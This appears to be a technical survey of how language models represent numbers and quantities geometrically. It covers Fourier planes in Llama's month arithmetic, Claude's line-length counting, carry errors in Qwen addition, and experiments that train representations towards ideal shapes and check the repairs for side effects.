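On each plane, the angle of the sum is the total of the angles of the two numbers being added, minus a full turn where necessary. The short periods separate neighbours. For example, 10 and 11 are 180° apart on the plane with period 2, but only 7° apart on the plane with period 50. The long periods separate numbers that end in the same digit. 10, 20 and 30 coincide on the planes with periods 2, 5 and 10, but the plane with period 20 separates 10 from 20, and the plane with period 50 separates 10 from 30.

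A group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, does most of the addition. They form one cluster for each period, and each cluster writes to the plane with that period. Every neuron multiplies two values that it reads from the activation. In about 17 of the 28, one value mainly follows the starting value and the other mainly follows the offset, at least for questions about hours. Adding angles requires products like these, as in the clock method. No single neuron produces the sum, but the combined output of a cluster points at roughly the right angle.

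Later layers then turn 10 into October. A ring of twelve months appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, so a researcher looking for it at layer 18 would wrongly conclude that the model no longer encoded the month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the conversion happens.

To test this account, they searched for small subspaces where swapping coordinates between two prompts would change the answer as predicted. Just before the neurons of layer 18, swapping the month worked in 93 per cent of test pairs and swapping the offset worked in 98 per cent. Just after them, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping the result worked in 85 per cent.

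Swaps between different tasks give better evidence. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", and copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to make it answer 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers in addition prompts, although the answer to both is March, so at this point the model has the full sum and has not yet reduced it to a month. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 81 to 37 per cent on month questions with offsets up to 12, and from 95 to 24 per cent on addition.

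To steer the model's answers on the Fourier planes, Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the radius of the points by ten, and steering still largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". For weekdays, they had to number Monday as 5 to explain the swap results, but as 2 to steer the model. They say that they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### Where the month answers go wrong

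Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the same model on every month question with a sum of up to 96, and it got 36.3 per cent right. The accuracies below for sums of 13 to 24 and 37 to 48 are calculated from the figures they report for wider ranges.

| Sum of month and offset | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | 66 | 100% |
| 13–24 | 144 | 69% |
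| 25–36 | 144 | 28% |
| 37–48 | 144 | 18% |
| 49–96 | 576 | 27% |

Guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy depends heavily on the range, because four-fifths of the questions have sums above 24. When Feucht and colleagues stopped at an offset of 24, accuracy was 65.3 per cent.

The offset alone does not explain the errors. Among questions with offsets up to 12, the model got every question right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only two-thirds of those that went past December. "Four months after November" is harder for the model than "four months after January", but the two would be equally hard if it were moving around a ring.

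Two of the swaps in the table above suggest that the error is in the readout. The first took the result from questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and put it into an addition prompt. The model then gave the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63 per cent of cases. The other 37 per cent are weak evidence of wrong sums, because this swap works only a little more than 60 per cent of the time across all month questions, including those the model gets right.

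The opposite swap put the result of an addition into a month question. The model is 97 per cent accurate at addition, so these results were nearly always correct, but it still chose the wrong month more often as the sum grew, much as it did in ordinary runs. This makes sense if converting the sum to a month is the hard part. Turning 10 into October only requires knowing that October is the tenth month, whereas turning 30 into June requires subtracting 24 first. Llama is also bad at direct questions about remainders, such as "what is (a + b) mod 12?"

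However, attempts to repair the model gave evidence against a faulty conversion. Todd and colleagues trained small additions to single layers on sums up to 24 and tested them on sums from 25 to 36. Those added at layer 14 or earlier fixed nearly all the errors, but those added later hardly helped. The team found this surprising because a faulty conversion should be easiest to fix in the layers that do the converting.

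Todd and colleagues also copied part of the layer 18 activation from a repaired model into the original one. They chose the 16 directions that had changed most. Accuracy rose from 36.3 per cent to between 65 and 69 per cent, so the original model's unchanged later layers can produce the right month if they receive a suitable activation. The researchers interpret the copied part as mainly a cleaner representation of the sum, because replacing it with its average over all questions with the same sum preserved most of the gain.

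But the sum determines the month, so an activation that depends only on the sum could also contain the month. The repaired early layers might be partly converting the sum to a month themselves, bypassing the weak conversion. We could test this by copying the repaired activation for "twenty months after October" into an addition prompt and checking whether the model answers 30 (the sum) or 6 (June). The swaps on the unrepaired model are good evidence that the conversion fails, but we do not yet know whether it fails because the method is wrong or because the sum it receives is too noisy.

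### Counting characters on a line

Emails, source code and court judgments often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A language model predicting such text must also predict the line breaks, although its input is a sequence of tokens with no visual layout. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, ending in "also called". The word "tin" fits, because with its space it brings the total to 46. The word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break first.

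In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) worked out how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of the current line. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. A linear probe after layer 1 recovers this character count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a winding curve rather than a straight line. It takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance.

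At the tokens that mark line breaks, the model represents the width k of earlier lines on a similar curve. It compares k with the count i using attention heads, which score each earlier token by taking the dot product of a vector computed from the current token and a vector computed from the earlier one. If i and k were represented as plain numbers on a line, this score would behave like i × k, so it would grow with both numbers and have no peak where they are nearly equal.

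Now suppose that both lie on a circle, at angles 360° × i/T and 360° × k/T. If the head rotates one of the circles by a fixed angle, the score becomes

cos(360° × (k − i − ε)/T)

where ε depends on the size of the rotation. The score is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

One large circle would separate similar character counts poorly. With T = 150 and ε = 5, the score is 1 when 5 characters remain and still 0.91 when 15 remain. Adding a circle with T = 30, where the scores are 1 and −0.5, changes the totals to 2 and 0.41. This is a simplified version of what Claude does, but it illustrates why extra bends in the curve are useful, since shorter periods make the scores differ more, as they do in month arithmetic.

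In Claude's residual stream, the directions for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads transforms them, the similarity between a count and a slightly larger width is close to 1. A single head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because the head examined most closely gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different values of ε together produce an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining.

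Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from the words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues computed this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It separated places that needed a line break from places that didn't with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word.

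They also tested whether the model uses the count. Erasing the subspace that represents the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, which changed the probability that the model would start a new line. Changing only six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

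### Line breaks that come too early

Todd and colleagues looked for the same representation in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe recovered the count best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. The averages formed a helix-like curve, with 96.8 per cent of their variance in three dimensions. Erasing those dimensions raised the average line-break error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. These tests covered the count but not its comparison with the line width, so the rest of the mechanism in Llama is an assumption based on Claude.

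To measure the error, they wrapped 300 documents at widths of up to 300 characters and recorded where the model first predicted a line break. For example, if the limit is 120 characters and the model breaks after 90 when the next word would have ended at 96, the break is 24 characters early. The average error was 13.5 characters. It grew with the width and shrank with more earlier lines in the prompt. With only one to three earlier lines, it was 32.9 characters.

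The average does not describe a typical line well. About two-thirds of the breaks were in acceptable places, and the base model's high average comes largely from breaks that were 40 to 100 or more characters early.

The mechanism has two inputs, the count and the width, and the pattern of errors helps show which one is at fault. A faulty count should cause about as much error after ten lines as after one, but an estimate of the width can improve with every line. The errors shrink as lines accumulate, so a poor estimate of the width is the more likely cause in short prompts.

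One line contains enough information to estimate the width. If a line has 142 characters and the next word has eight letters, the limit must be between 142 and 150. But after one line, the model may not know that there is a limit at all, because the line could be a heading or a short paragraph. Replacing the width representation in a short prompt with the one from a long prompt would test this. If this explanation is right, the errors should mostly disappear.

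For long lines, comparison with the ideal geometry is a misleading test of whether the representation breaks down. Todd and colleagues fitted a helix to counts of up to 150 characters, with one turn every 155 characters. It accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in Llama's activations for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent for counts from 20 to 300. The helix makes a second turn after 155 characters, while Llama's curve does not in those three dimensions. The drop therefore shows that the predicted shape is wrong for long lines, but not whether Llama can tell 200 characters from 210. A probe trained on long lines would be a better test of that.

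### Whether rare values are to blame

Todd and colleagues suggest that both patterns of errors arise because the values involved are rare in the training text. If the statistics of that text determine a representation's shape, as Karkada and colleagues argue, the model should represent rare values less accurately and make more mistakes with them. Writers seldom mention an offset of 70 months or produce lines of 280 characters, and the model does badly on both.

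The character count fits this explanation well. A line of 150 characters passes through every smaller count, so small counts are more common than large ones. In Claude, the features that represent the count respond to wider ranges as the count grows, so the model distinguishes large counts less finely.

However, Todd and colleagues did not measure how often any value appears in training text, and they say only that the errors are consistent with the explanation. Rare values in these tasks also differ from common ones in other ways. The model must add up more tokens for a longer line, so small errors can accumulate more, and it must subtract more twelves for a larger month sum. Either difference could produce the same errors in a model that had seen all the values equally often.

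Rarity doesn't explain some of the month results well. Accuracy is higher for sums of 49 to 96 than for sums of 37 to 48, although larger offsets are presumably rarer. The model also struggles with questions that go past December even when the offset is small, which the conversion step explains more easily.

There is also no direct evidence that the values the model fails on are the ones with distorted representations. Todd and colleagues report that Llama's Fourier planes are noisier than the ideal, but their measure pools all the sums together. A better test would compare individual sums within a plane. On the plane with period 10, the sums 7, 17, 27 and 37 should all sit at the same point. If the model represents rare values less accurately, the centroids for 27 and 37 should lie farther from that point than the centroid for 7, or their activations should scatter more widely, and these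 differences should predict which questions the model gets wrong.

Another test would compare offsets of similar size but different frequency. People often write "eighteen months" but rarely "seventeen months" or "nineteen months". If frequency matters, the model should do better on eighteen than on its neighbours, after accounting for how many times it must subtract twelve to answer each question. The strongest test would be to train small models on text in which the researcher controls how often each value appears.

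### Errors close to a carry

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in longer additions can concentrate at certain values even when those values are not rare. The study tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so at each digit it has to predict the carry from columns it has not yet written.

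When the last-layer activations for a digit in the middle of the answer were reduced to two dimensions, they formed ten regions, one for each digit. Each region contained three strands, one for each possible carry (0, 1 or 2). Correct answers were mostly in the dense parts of the strands, while errors were mostly in the sparse gaps between regions.

The strands connect in a regular way. For example, if the digits in a column add up to 1, the model should write 1, 2 or 3 for a carry of 0, 1 or 2. The activations for these three cases lie along one path through the regions for 1, 2 and 3. Errors happen when an activation slips along this path into a neighbouring region, which makes the digit wrong by one.

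To explain the slips, Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, which estimates the carry before rounding down. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the digit is 6 and the full answer is 651. They propose that the model estimates the potential with random noise and then rounds down. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a potential of 1.51 will almost never lead to a mistake, because the estimate would have to fall below 1 or reach 2. With a potential of 1.95, the estimate will reach 2 about 31 per cent of the time, and the digit will then be one too high.

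Errors should therefore be common when the potential is just above or below a whole number and rare in between. Wen and colleagues report that the model's errors follow this pattern. They also found that the potential increases smoothly along each path in the activations, as we would expect if the model represents it as a continuous quantity.

The location of the errors in the picture is weaker evidence. At the last layer, the model picks the digit whose direction best matches the activation, so any close decision will lie between two regions, whatever caused the uncertainty. Wen and colleagues also infer the model's internal carry from its answer, by assuming that it adds up the current column correctly. They checked this assumption separately, but it makes every wrong digit count as a wrong carry. The link with the potential is more convincing because we can calculate the potential from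 the problem alone.

Under this explanation, the model should make many more mistakes at a potential of 1.95 than at 1.85, even though the two are about equally common in random additions. Sorting the errors by the digit in the correct answer would hide this pattern, because every digit occurs with potentials both close to and far from a whole number.

The error also arises at a different step from the one in month arithmetic, where Llama often computes the right sum but converts it into the wrong month. Here the estimate of the carry, an input to the final step, seems to be too noisy. Simple probes could often read both the correct digit and the model's wrong answer from the same activation. Wen and colleagues used this to catch mistakes while the model was writing. They decoded the column's sum and the carry potential separately, checked whether the two agreed with the digit the model was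 about to write, and report that correcting the mismatches significantly improved its accuracy.

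## Training a representation towards its ideal shape

Todd and colleagues tried to repair Llama's month arithmetic by adjusting its weights to move the activations at one layer closer to their ideal geometry. They never compared the model's answers with the correct ones, as ordinary fine-tuning would.

### A loss that measures only shape

They froze Llama's 8 billion weights and trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights whose output the model adds to that of an existing layer. For the months task, the LoRA had about 55,000 weights and was in layer 4. They measured the shape at the last token of the question in layer 18, where the model adds the offset to the month. They used linear probes to find each activation's position on eight Fourier planes, four for the month and four for the offset, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They fitted the probes on plain additions such as "6+8=" rather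 than questions about months.

On a plane with period T, the ideal position for the number v is a point uᵥ on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 360° × v/T. Todd and colleagues used Procrustes alignment once, before training, to lay the ideal circle over the original model's centroids, and then kept the targets fixed:

μᵥ = centre + α r₀ Q uᵥ

Here Q is the best rotation or reflection, r₀ is the typical distance of the original centroids from their centre (the root mean square), and α sets how large the target ring is compared with the original one. The loss has two parts:

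L = L_mean + λ L_spread

L_mean = (1/n) Σ ‖mᵥ − μᵥ‖² / r₀²

L_spread = (σ/σ₀ − τ)²

In the first part, mᵥ is the current centroid for value v, and n is the number of values. In the second, σ is the typical distance of activations from their own centroid, σ₀ is the same distance before training, and τ is the target ratio.

We can calculate the mean loss for the six-value ring that illustrated Procrustes alignment, where five centroids are in place and the sixth is at (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The mean squared distance of the centroids from their centre, r₀², is 1.05. With α = 1, the target for the faulty centroid is (1.02, 0.20), which is 0.40 away, so its term in the loss is 0.16/1.05 = 0.15. The other five terms add up to 0.08 rather than 0 because the faulty centroid also affected the alignment. The mean loss is 0.23/6, or 0.038. Training would bring the faulty centroid most of the way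 back but leave it 0.2 too high, and would pull the five correct ones slightly out of place.

For the months task, Todd and colleagues set α to 1.45, which makes the target ring 45 per cent larger than the original. In the six-value example, this raises the loss to 0.26, and a perfectly shaped ring of the original size would still have a loss of 0.45² = 0.20. So most of the loss at the start of training can come from the ring's size. They set τ to 1.25, which lets the clusters grow by 25 per cent, so the clusters become about 14 per cent tighter relative to the ring.

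The loss doesn't use the answers, but researchers need to know each question's month and offset to assign it to a centroid, and the answer follows from those two labels. The method therefore doesn't reduce the information they need for this task. It could do so where they know the factors behind an input but not the correct output, which is the use Todd and colleagues suggest for models trained on biological data.

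### What happened to the month answers

They trained on questions with sums up to 24 and tested on sums up to 96. For comparison, they trained LoRAs with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

| Model | Sums 2–24 (trained) | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, best setting (442,000 weights) | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
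| Ordinary fine-tuning, same size and layer as the geometric LoRA | 100% | 68.2% | 30.7% | 54.3% |
| Geometric loss (55,000 weights) | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 73.3% |

The difference between 73.3 and 71.9 per cent means little, since the geometric result varied by about 4 points between training runs. Across the columns, ordinary fine-tuning did better on the sums it had trained on and those just beyond them, while the geometric loss did better far outside the training range. Todd and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually generalised only about one twelve-month cycle beyond its training data, whichever range they trained on.

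The periods of the planes may explain the longer reach. An offset of 70 has the same target as an offset of 10 on all four planes, because the difference of 60 is a multiple of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training offsets run from 1 to 23, so they cover every position on every ring. Larger offsets reuse these targets, although the model still has to place the new numbers there.

The headline scores are also too high, because Todd and colleagues tried many combinations of layer, rank and other settings, then picked the best LoRA of each kind using the same questions they reported scores on. When they chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8 per cent overall. On sums from 37 to 96, the ordinary method scored 44.7 per cent and the geometric method 45.9 per cent, against 25.6 per cent for the original model. That is still a large improvement, and the two methods are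 still about equal.

When the two were compared at the same layer and rank, the geometric loss did better in 61 of 85 pairs overall and in 73 of 85 on sums from 37 to 96. The comparison isn't quite even, because the geometric loss has extra settings, such as the size of the ring, which the researchers had already tuned on the same task.

### How much the circle matters

Several control experiments changed the target and kept everything else the same.

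| Target for month and offset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Ideal rings on random planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal rings, with the numbers shuffled among the positions | 10.2% |
| A probe's reading should equal the number | 45.9% |
| Numbers evenly spaced along a line | 60.5% |
| The model's own centroids, spread out by a factor of 1.45 | 61.9% |
| Ideal positions, period 2 only | 63.0% |
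| Ideal rings, periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 | 73.3% |

The random planes and the shuffled numbers are the most important controls because they rule out the possibility that just any extra training on these questions helps. Shuffling the numbers brought the model's accuracy close to the 8 per cent it would get by guessing, so the planes are connected to how the model works out its answers.

In the lower rows, separating the values from one another seems to account for most of the improvement, and the circular shape for perhaps another 10 points. Enlarging the model's own imperfect centroids without correcting their shape produced about 70 per cent of the full gain. So did using period 2 alone, where the "ring" is two points, one for odd numbers and one for even. Adding more planes did not help, and accuracy with more than six periods was lower than with one.

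Todd and colleagues also tried pulling each activation towards its target, instead of only the centroid. Without the spread term, the clusters collapsed almost to single points and accuracy was 45.0 per cent. With it, accuracy reached 69.6 per cent. The model apparently needs the variation inside a cluster, such as the differences between questions that share an offset but name different months. The centroid version does nearly as well without the spread term as with it, at 71.2 per cent.

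### Line breaks

For line breaking, they measured the shape at layer 5, where probes read the character count best. The target was the helix with one turn every 155 characters. Two probes gave the angle around the helix, and a third gave the count along it. They trained LoRAs in layers 0 to 5 on documents wrapped at widths from 20 to 150 characters, and tested them on widths up to 300. The ordinary and geometric LoRAs had the same size, position and training data, so this comparison has fewer confounds than the one for months.

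| Model | Mean error (characters) | Fit to the helix (R², counts 20–150) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Geometric loss | 7.3 | 0.93 |

The geometric loss reduced the error at 95 per cent of the combinations of line width and number of earlier lines, including widths twice as large as any in training. Most of the gain comes from removing the worst mistakes. The repaired model breaks lines too early more often than the original did, but by many fewer characters.

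Ordinary fine-tuning worked better than the helix loss, probably because the helix loss trains only the character count. The largest original errors came in short prompts, where the likely problem is the estimate of the line's maximum width. With one to three earlier lines, ordinary fine-tuning cut the error from 32.9 to 6.8 characters, and the gap between the two methods was widest. With five or more earlier lines, they were within about 0.4 characters of each other.

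The helix itself contributed little. Training a probe's reading to equal the count, without a helix, gave an error of 7.9 characters, compared with 7.3 for the helix. An ideal helix in a random three-dimensional subspace reduced the error to 10.6, nearly half of the full improvement. The random subspace had done harm in the months task but helped here, so at least part of the line-break gain seems to come from making the count more prominent, regardless of where in the activation.

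The last column of the table is the best evidence against a simple link between shape and error. Ordinary fine-tuning removed two-thirds of the error but hardly changed the helix, while the geometric loss made the helix almost perfect but removed less than half of the error.

### Corrected planes, uncorrected answers

If the distorted planes caused the wrong answers, correcting the planes alone should correct the answers. Todd and colleagues tested this by patching. They ran a repaired model and the original on the same question, and replaced the original's coordinates on the eight supervised planes with the repaired ones. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, no more than when they patched a random subspace of the same size. The result was the same whether the repaired model came from ordinary fine-tuning or from the geometric loss. For line breaks, patching the three helix coordinates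 reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

The gain was present at the same layer, but in other directions. Patching the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of it. These directions mainly carry the sum, or possibly the month computed from it. With the geometric LoRA, patching a single direction gave 49.2 per cent, and patching 64 gave 73.0 per cent, almost the whole gain. For line breaking, the improvement was spread over more directions. Patching 16 directions at layer 5 made the error worse (16.1 characters), and recovering 68 per cent of the improvement took 1,024 of the 4,096 directions.

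Todd and colleagues conclude that geometric supervision has benefits beyond the representations it targets. This complicates the use of geometry for diagnosis, because it suggests that the distortion they measured did not cause the wrong answers. The failed patch has at least two other possible explanations.

One possible reason is that the patch came too late. Feucht and colleagues found that swapping the month changed Llama's answer when done just before the neurons of layer 18 did the addition, but mostly failed just after. If Todd and colleagues patched the activation after those neurons, the model had already added the two inputs, and the later layers made little use of them. The directions that changed most carry the sum, which suggests that the patch did come after the addition. In that case it was almost bound to fail, and its failure is weak evidence on whether distorted inputs caused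 the errors. Patching the same planes one layer earlier would settle the matter.

The other explanation is that the probes read the factor from directions that the model itself hardly uses. Yao and colleagues argued that the direction that reads a factor need not be the one that changes it. An ablation in the line-break task supports this explanation. Erasing the three main directions that PCA finds in the count's curve greatly increased the error, but erasing the three probe directions that the loss trains had little effect for widths up to 150. This would explain why correcting the coordinates along the probe directions by hand does so little.

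Either explanation is compatible with the success of the training. The LoRA changes layers well before the point where the probes measure the shape, so training it to improve the shape may also improve the answers, even if changing the shape directly at that point would not. If the early layers represent numbers noisily, the planes would be ragged and the answers wrong, and training that cleaned up the planes by reducing this noise would also help the answers. The distorted shape and the errors would then have the same cause, so the shape could help diagnose the errors, but correcting it would not be guaranteed to fix them.

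A model trained on a measure may learn to satisfy it without gaining the property it is meant to detect. A tiny LoRA in one early layer has little capacity to do this. When Todd and colleagues applied the geometric loss to a LoRA spread over layers 0 to 17, with 18 times as many weights, accuracy rose on sums from 25 to 48 (77.1 per cent) but fell on sums from 49 to 96 (51.2 per cent). This is consistent with the concern, but it could also be ordinary overfitting.

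### Moving four numbers back into line

Correcting the input vectors avoids the problem of timing, since every later layer depends on them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) did this on a very small scale, independently of Goodfire, in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They used models that have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999, and trained a probe that assumes the numbers' embeddings follow sine waves. For most models, the probe nearly always identified numbers correctly that it had not seen in training.

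In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded only 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. The researchers froze the probe and adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers until it decoded them correctly, which moved the embeddings towards the pattern that the other numbers follow. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions involving any of the four, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications.

Because this experiment changed nothing else in the model, it gives more direct evidence than the LoRA experiments that a misplaced representation causes errors. Misread numbers were involved in only about 5 per cent of the same model's addition errors, so even a perfect repair would leave most of those errors. Kadlčík and colleagues describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale.

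They also found that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, do not follow the sine pattern well, even though the model gets only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. Training the embeddings towards this ideal shape could therefore do little to improve its addition.

### More examples, or a better encoding

Researchers can instead train on the values that the model gets wrong. When Todd and colleagues fine-tuned on month questions with sums up to 96, accuracy was 100 per cent. Where researchers can write the correct answers, this is simpler and better than any geometric loss. The choice is harder when they can label only part of the range. Fine-tuning all 8 billion weights on sums up to 24 gave 63.2 per cent accuracy overall, and putting four worked examples in the prompt without any training gave 44.4 per cent.

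Some researchers change the geometry without choosing a factor. Pan and Wood (2026), in *GeoLAN*, trained models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with penalties that encourage activations to spread evenly in all directions and attention to be more diverse. The models' geometric measures improved and accuracy often stayed the same, and the benefits were clearest in mid-sized models. Unlike a repair, this training did not target a particular mistake.

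A researcher can also change how a factor enters the network. Ordinary language models split long numbers into several tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes two schemes that represent any number as one token. The first, xVal, multiplies a single learned vector by the number's value, which puts all numbers on a straight line. The second, FoNE, uses sines and cosines of the number with periods that are powers of 10, so that 847 sits at 252° on the circle with period 10, 169° on the circle with period 100 and 305° on the circle with period 1,000. The model therefore receives the Fourier planes in its input and doesn't have to learn them. The paper argues that neither scheme meets its criteria for a good encoding.

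The encoding also affects which shape a model learns. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), small models trained on addition develop circular representations when the numbers span several tokens, because each output token then requires a sum modulo 1,000. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the training algorithm. Changing the encoding therefore requires reconsidering the ideal geometry and usually retraining the model.

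In robotics, a policy can fail solely because of how its input is encoded. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (2026) studied policies that receive a description of the robot's body. It rewrote the descriptions of familiar robots in equivalent ways, for example by reversing the direction of a joint's axis. The policies did worse on these unchanged robots than on physically new ones. Translating the descriptions back into the original convention restored performance without changing any weights, and the outcome differed from the original in only 5 of 25,600 paired episodes. A researcher who looked only at the activations might have found a distorted shape and retrained the policy unnecessarily.

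*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) built the better encoding into the policy from the start by expressing object positions relative to the robot's hand, so that a given grasp looks the same wherever it happens on the table. When a benchmark swapped the objects' positions, this policy succeeded in 74.7 per cent of trials, while every baseline stayed below 30 per cent despite receiving the same observations. Making a standard transformer larger helped only modestly.

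### Distances from a simulator

The geometric targets above all came from theories of what the shape should be. Zhou (2026) instead measured the target in *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, which studies world models that have to remember something they can no longer observe. For example, an agent might be told "left" or "right" once, see nothing useful for many steps, and then earn a reward for choosing the side it was told. A model trained to predict only the next few observations can forget the cue and still have almost no prediction error.

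Zhou's remedy starts with a simulator. Given what the agent has observed, a program works out the probability of each hidden state, draws states from that distribution, restarts the simulator from them and tries some actions. A test in this example would skip the waiting period, choose "left" and record whether it earned the reward. If one history makes "left" 90 per cent likely and another makes it 20 per cent likely, the two histories are 0.7 apart on this test. The distance between histories is the weighted average over all tests:

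d(h, h′) = Σ w Δ(P, P′)

where P and P′ are the distributions of outcomes that the two histories lead to on a test, Δ is the difference between them and w is the test's weight. Zhou used 100 tests per environment, and ran each one 100 times for every history.

The training loss then adds a term to the ordinary prediction loss:

λ × average of (c‖z − z′‖ − d(h, h′))²

where z and z′ are the activations for the two histories and c is a scale that the program fits as it goes. This is the same idea as the loss on centroids, with one difference. It specifies how far apart the activations should be, not where they should lie, so it needs no Procrustes alignment.

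Zhou trained a second model to test whether the geometry matters or only the information. This model was given the same distances, but a separate small network learned to calculate them from the activations, so the activations could have any layout. A third model learned to predict the hidden variable itself, such as the location of the goal. Zhou tested all the models on six tasks, under familiar conditions and with values held out of training, such as a goal in a new corner or a pole with a new mass. The results for the grid world, where the agent has to reach a hidden goal, are typical.

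| What the extra training did | Success, familiar goals | Success, new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network calculates the distances | 79% | 51% |
| Model predicts the hidden variable | 84% | 74% |
| Activation distances match the test distances | 87% | 80% |
| The same, with the distances shuffled among pairs | 61% | 39% |

Across the six tasks, matching the distances directly was 26.1 points better under the new conditions, and 8.9 points better under familiar ones, than calculating them with a separate network. The separate network's distances agreed well with the true ones (rank correlation 0.91), but its activations were still badly laid out by Zhou's measure. The planner had the distance information but used it less effectively than when the distances were matched directly.

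The result is a little surprising, because this planner never calculates distances between activations. It ranks plans by predicted reward and value, so for any model with well-arranged activations there is an equivalent one with stretched activations that plans identically. Zhou proves this, and so claims only that aligning distances during training helps on these problems. It probably helps because training finds good predictions more easily when the activations are well arranged. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of this arrangement, because the separate network has about 263,000 more weights and passes its training signal back to the model by a different route.

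The advantage over predicting the hidden variable is much smaller, at 6.4 points under new conditions and 3.0 under familiar ones. The tests also take roughly 500 million simulator steps per environment, which the simpler method avoids. Both methods need the probability of each hidden state, but only the tests need a simulator that researchers can restart from those states. Someone who knows which factors matter has to design the tests. In the grid world, for instance, some tests move the agent to each of the four corners, including the one where the new goal appears, although training never puts a goal there. Zhou says the study covers new values of known factors, and makes no claim about factors the tests leave out.

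## Checking that a repair leaves the rest intact

Todd and colleagues aimed their month repair at eight planes, yet most of the improvement came from changes in directions that the loss did not measure. Those changes could just as easily have made the model worse at something nobody was checking.

### What to measure

A side effect is a change the repair was not meant to cause, so we can only test for one after deciding what should stay the same. Researchers choose measurements before the repair and run them on both the original and repaired networks. They count a difference as a side effect if it is larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

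The simplest measurement is accuracy on unrelated tasks, but it is coarse. Suppose the original network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the repaired network gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both still answer correctly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities detects the change:

KL = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Here p is the probability of each output before the repair and q is the probability after it. The divergence is 0 if the two networks give identical probabilities, and 0.33 bits in this example. Its average over ordinary text measures how much the repair changed the network's behaviour in general.

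Researchers can also repeat the geometric measurements on factors that the repair did not target. If repairing the representation of months puts the representation of weekdays out of order, that matters even if no test question has exposed the problem yet.

Finally, researchers can vary the repair's strength. A LoRA's output is multiplied by a number before the network adds it, so changing that number runs the repair at, say, half or double strength. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength should cut the divergence to about a quarter. A sudden jump in divergence suggests that the repair has pushed activations out of the range that later layers normally receive.

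### What the month and line-break repairs changed

Todd and colleagues tested the original and repaired versions of Llama on unrelated abilities. They used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths word problems), and measured how well each version predicts web pages, in bits per byte, and Wikipedia text, in perplexity. Lower is better on both measures. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

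| Model | Web pages (bits per byte) | Wikipedia (perplexity) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.709 | 7.75 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Months, geometric loss | 0.709 | 7.75 | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Months, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.710 | 7.78 | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Line breaks, geometric loss | 0.717 | 7.94 | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Line breaks, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.712 | 7.80 | 64.9% | 52.5% |

The month repairs barely changed scores on MMLU or GSM8K. The differences are no larger than the standard errors, which are roughly 0.4 points for MMLU, based on about 14,000 test questions, and 1.4 points for GSM8K, based on about 1,300.

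The geometric repair for line breaks lowered MMLU by 2.9 points, too much to be chance, and the other three scores also got worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents removed more of the line-break error and lowered MMLU by only 0.5 points.

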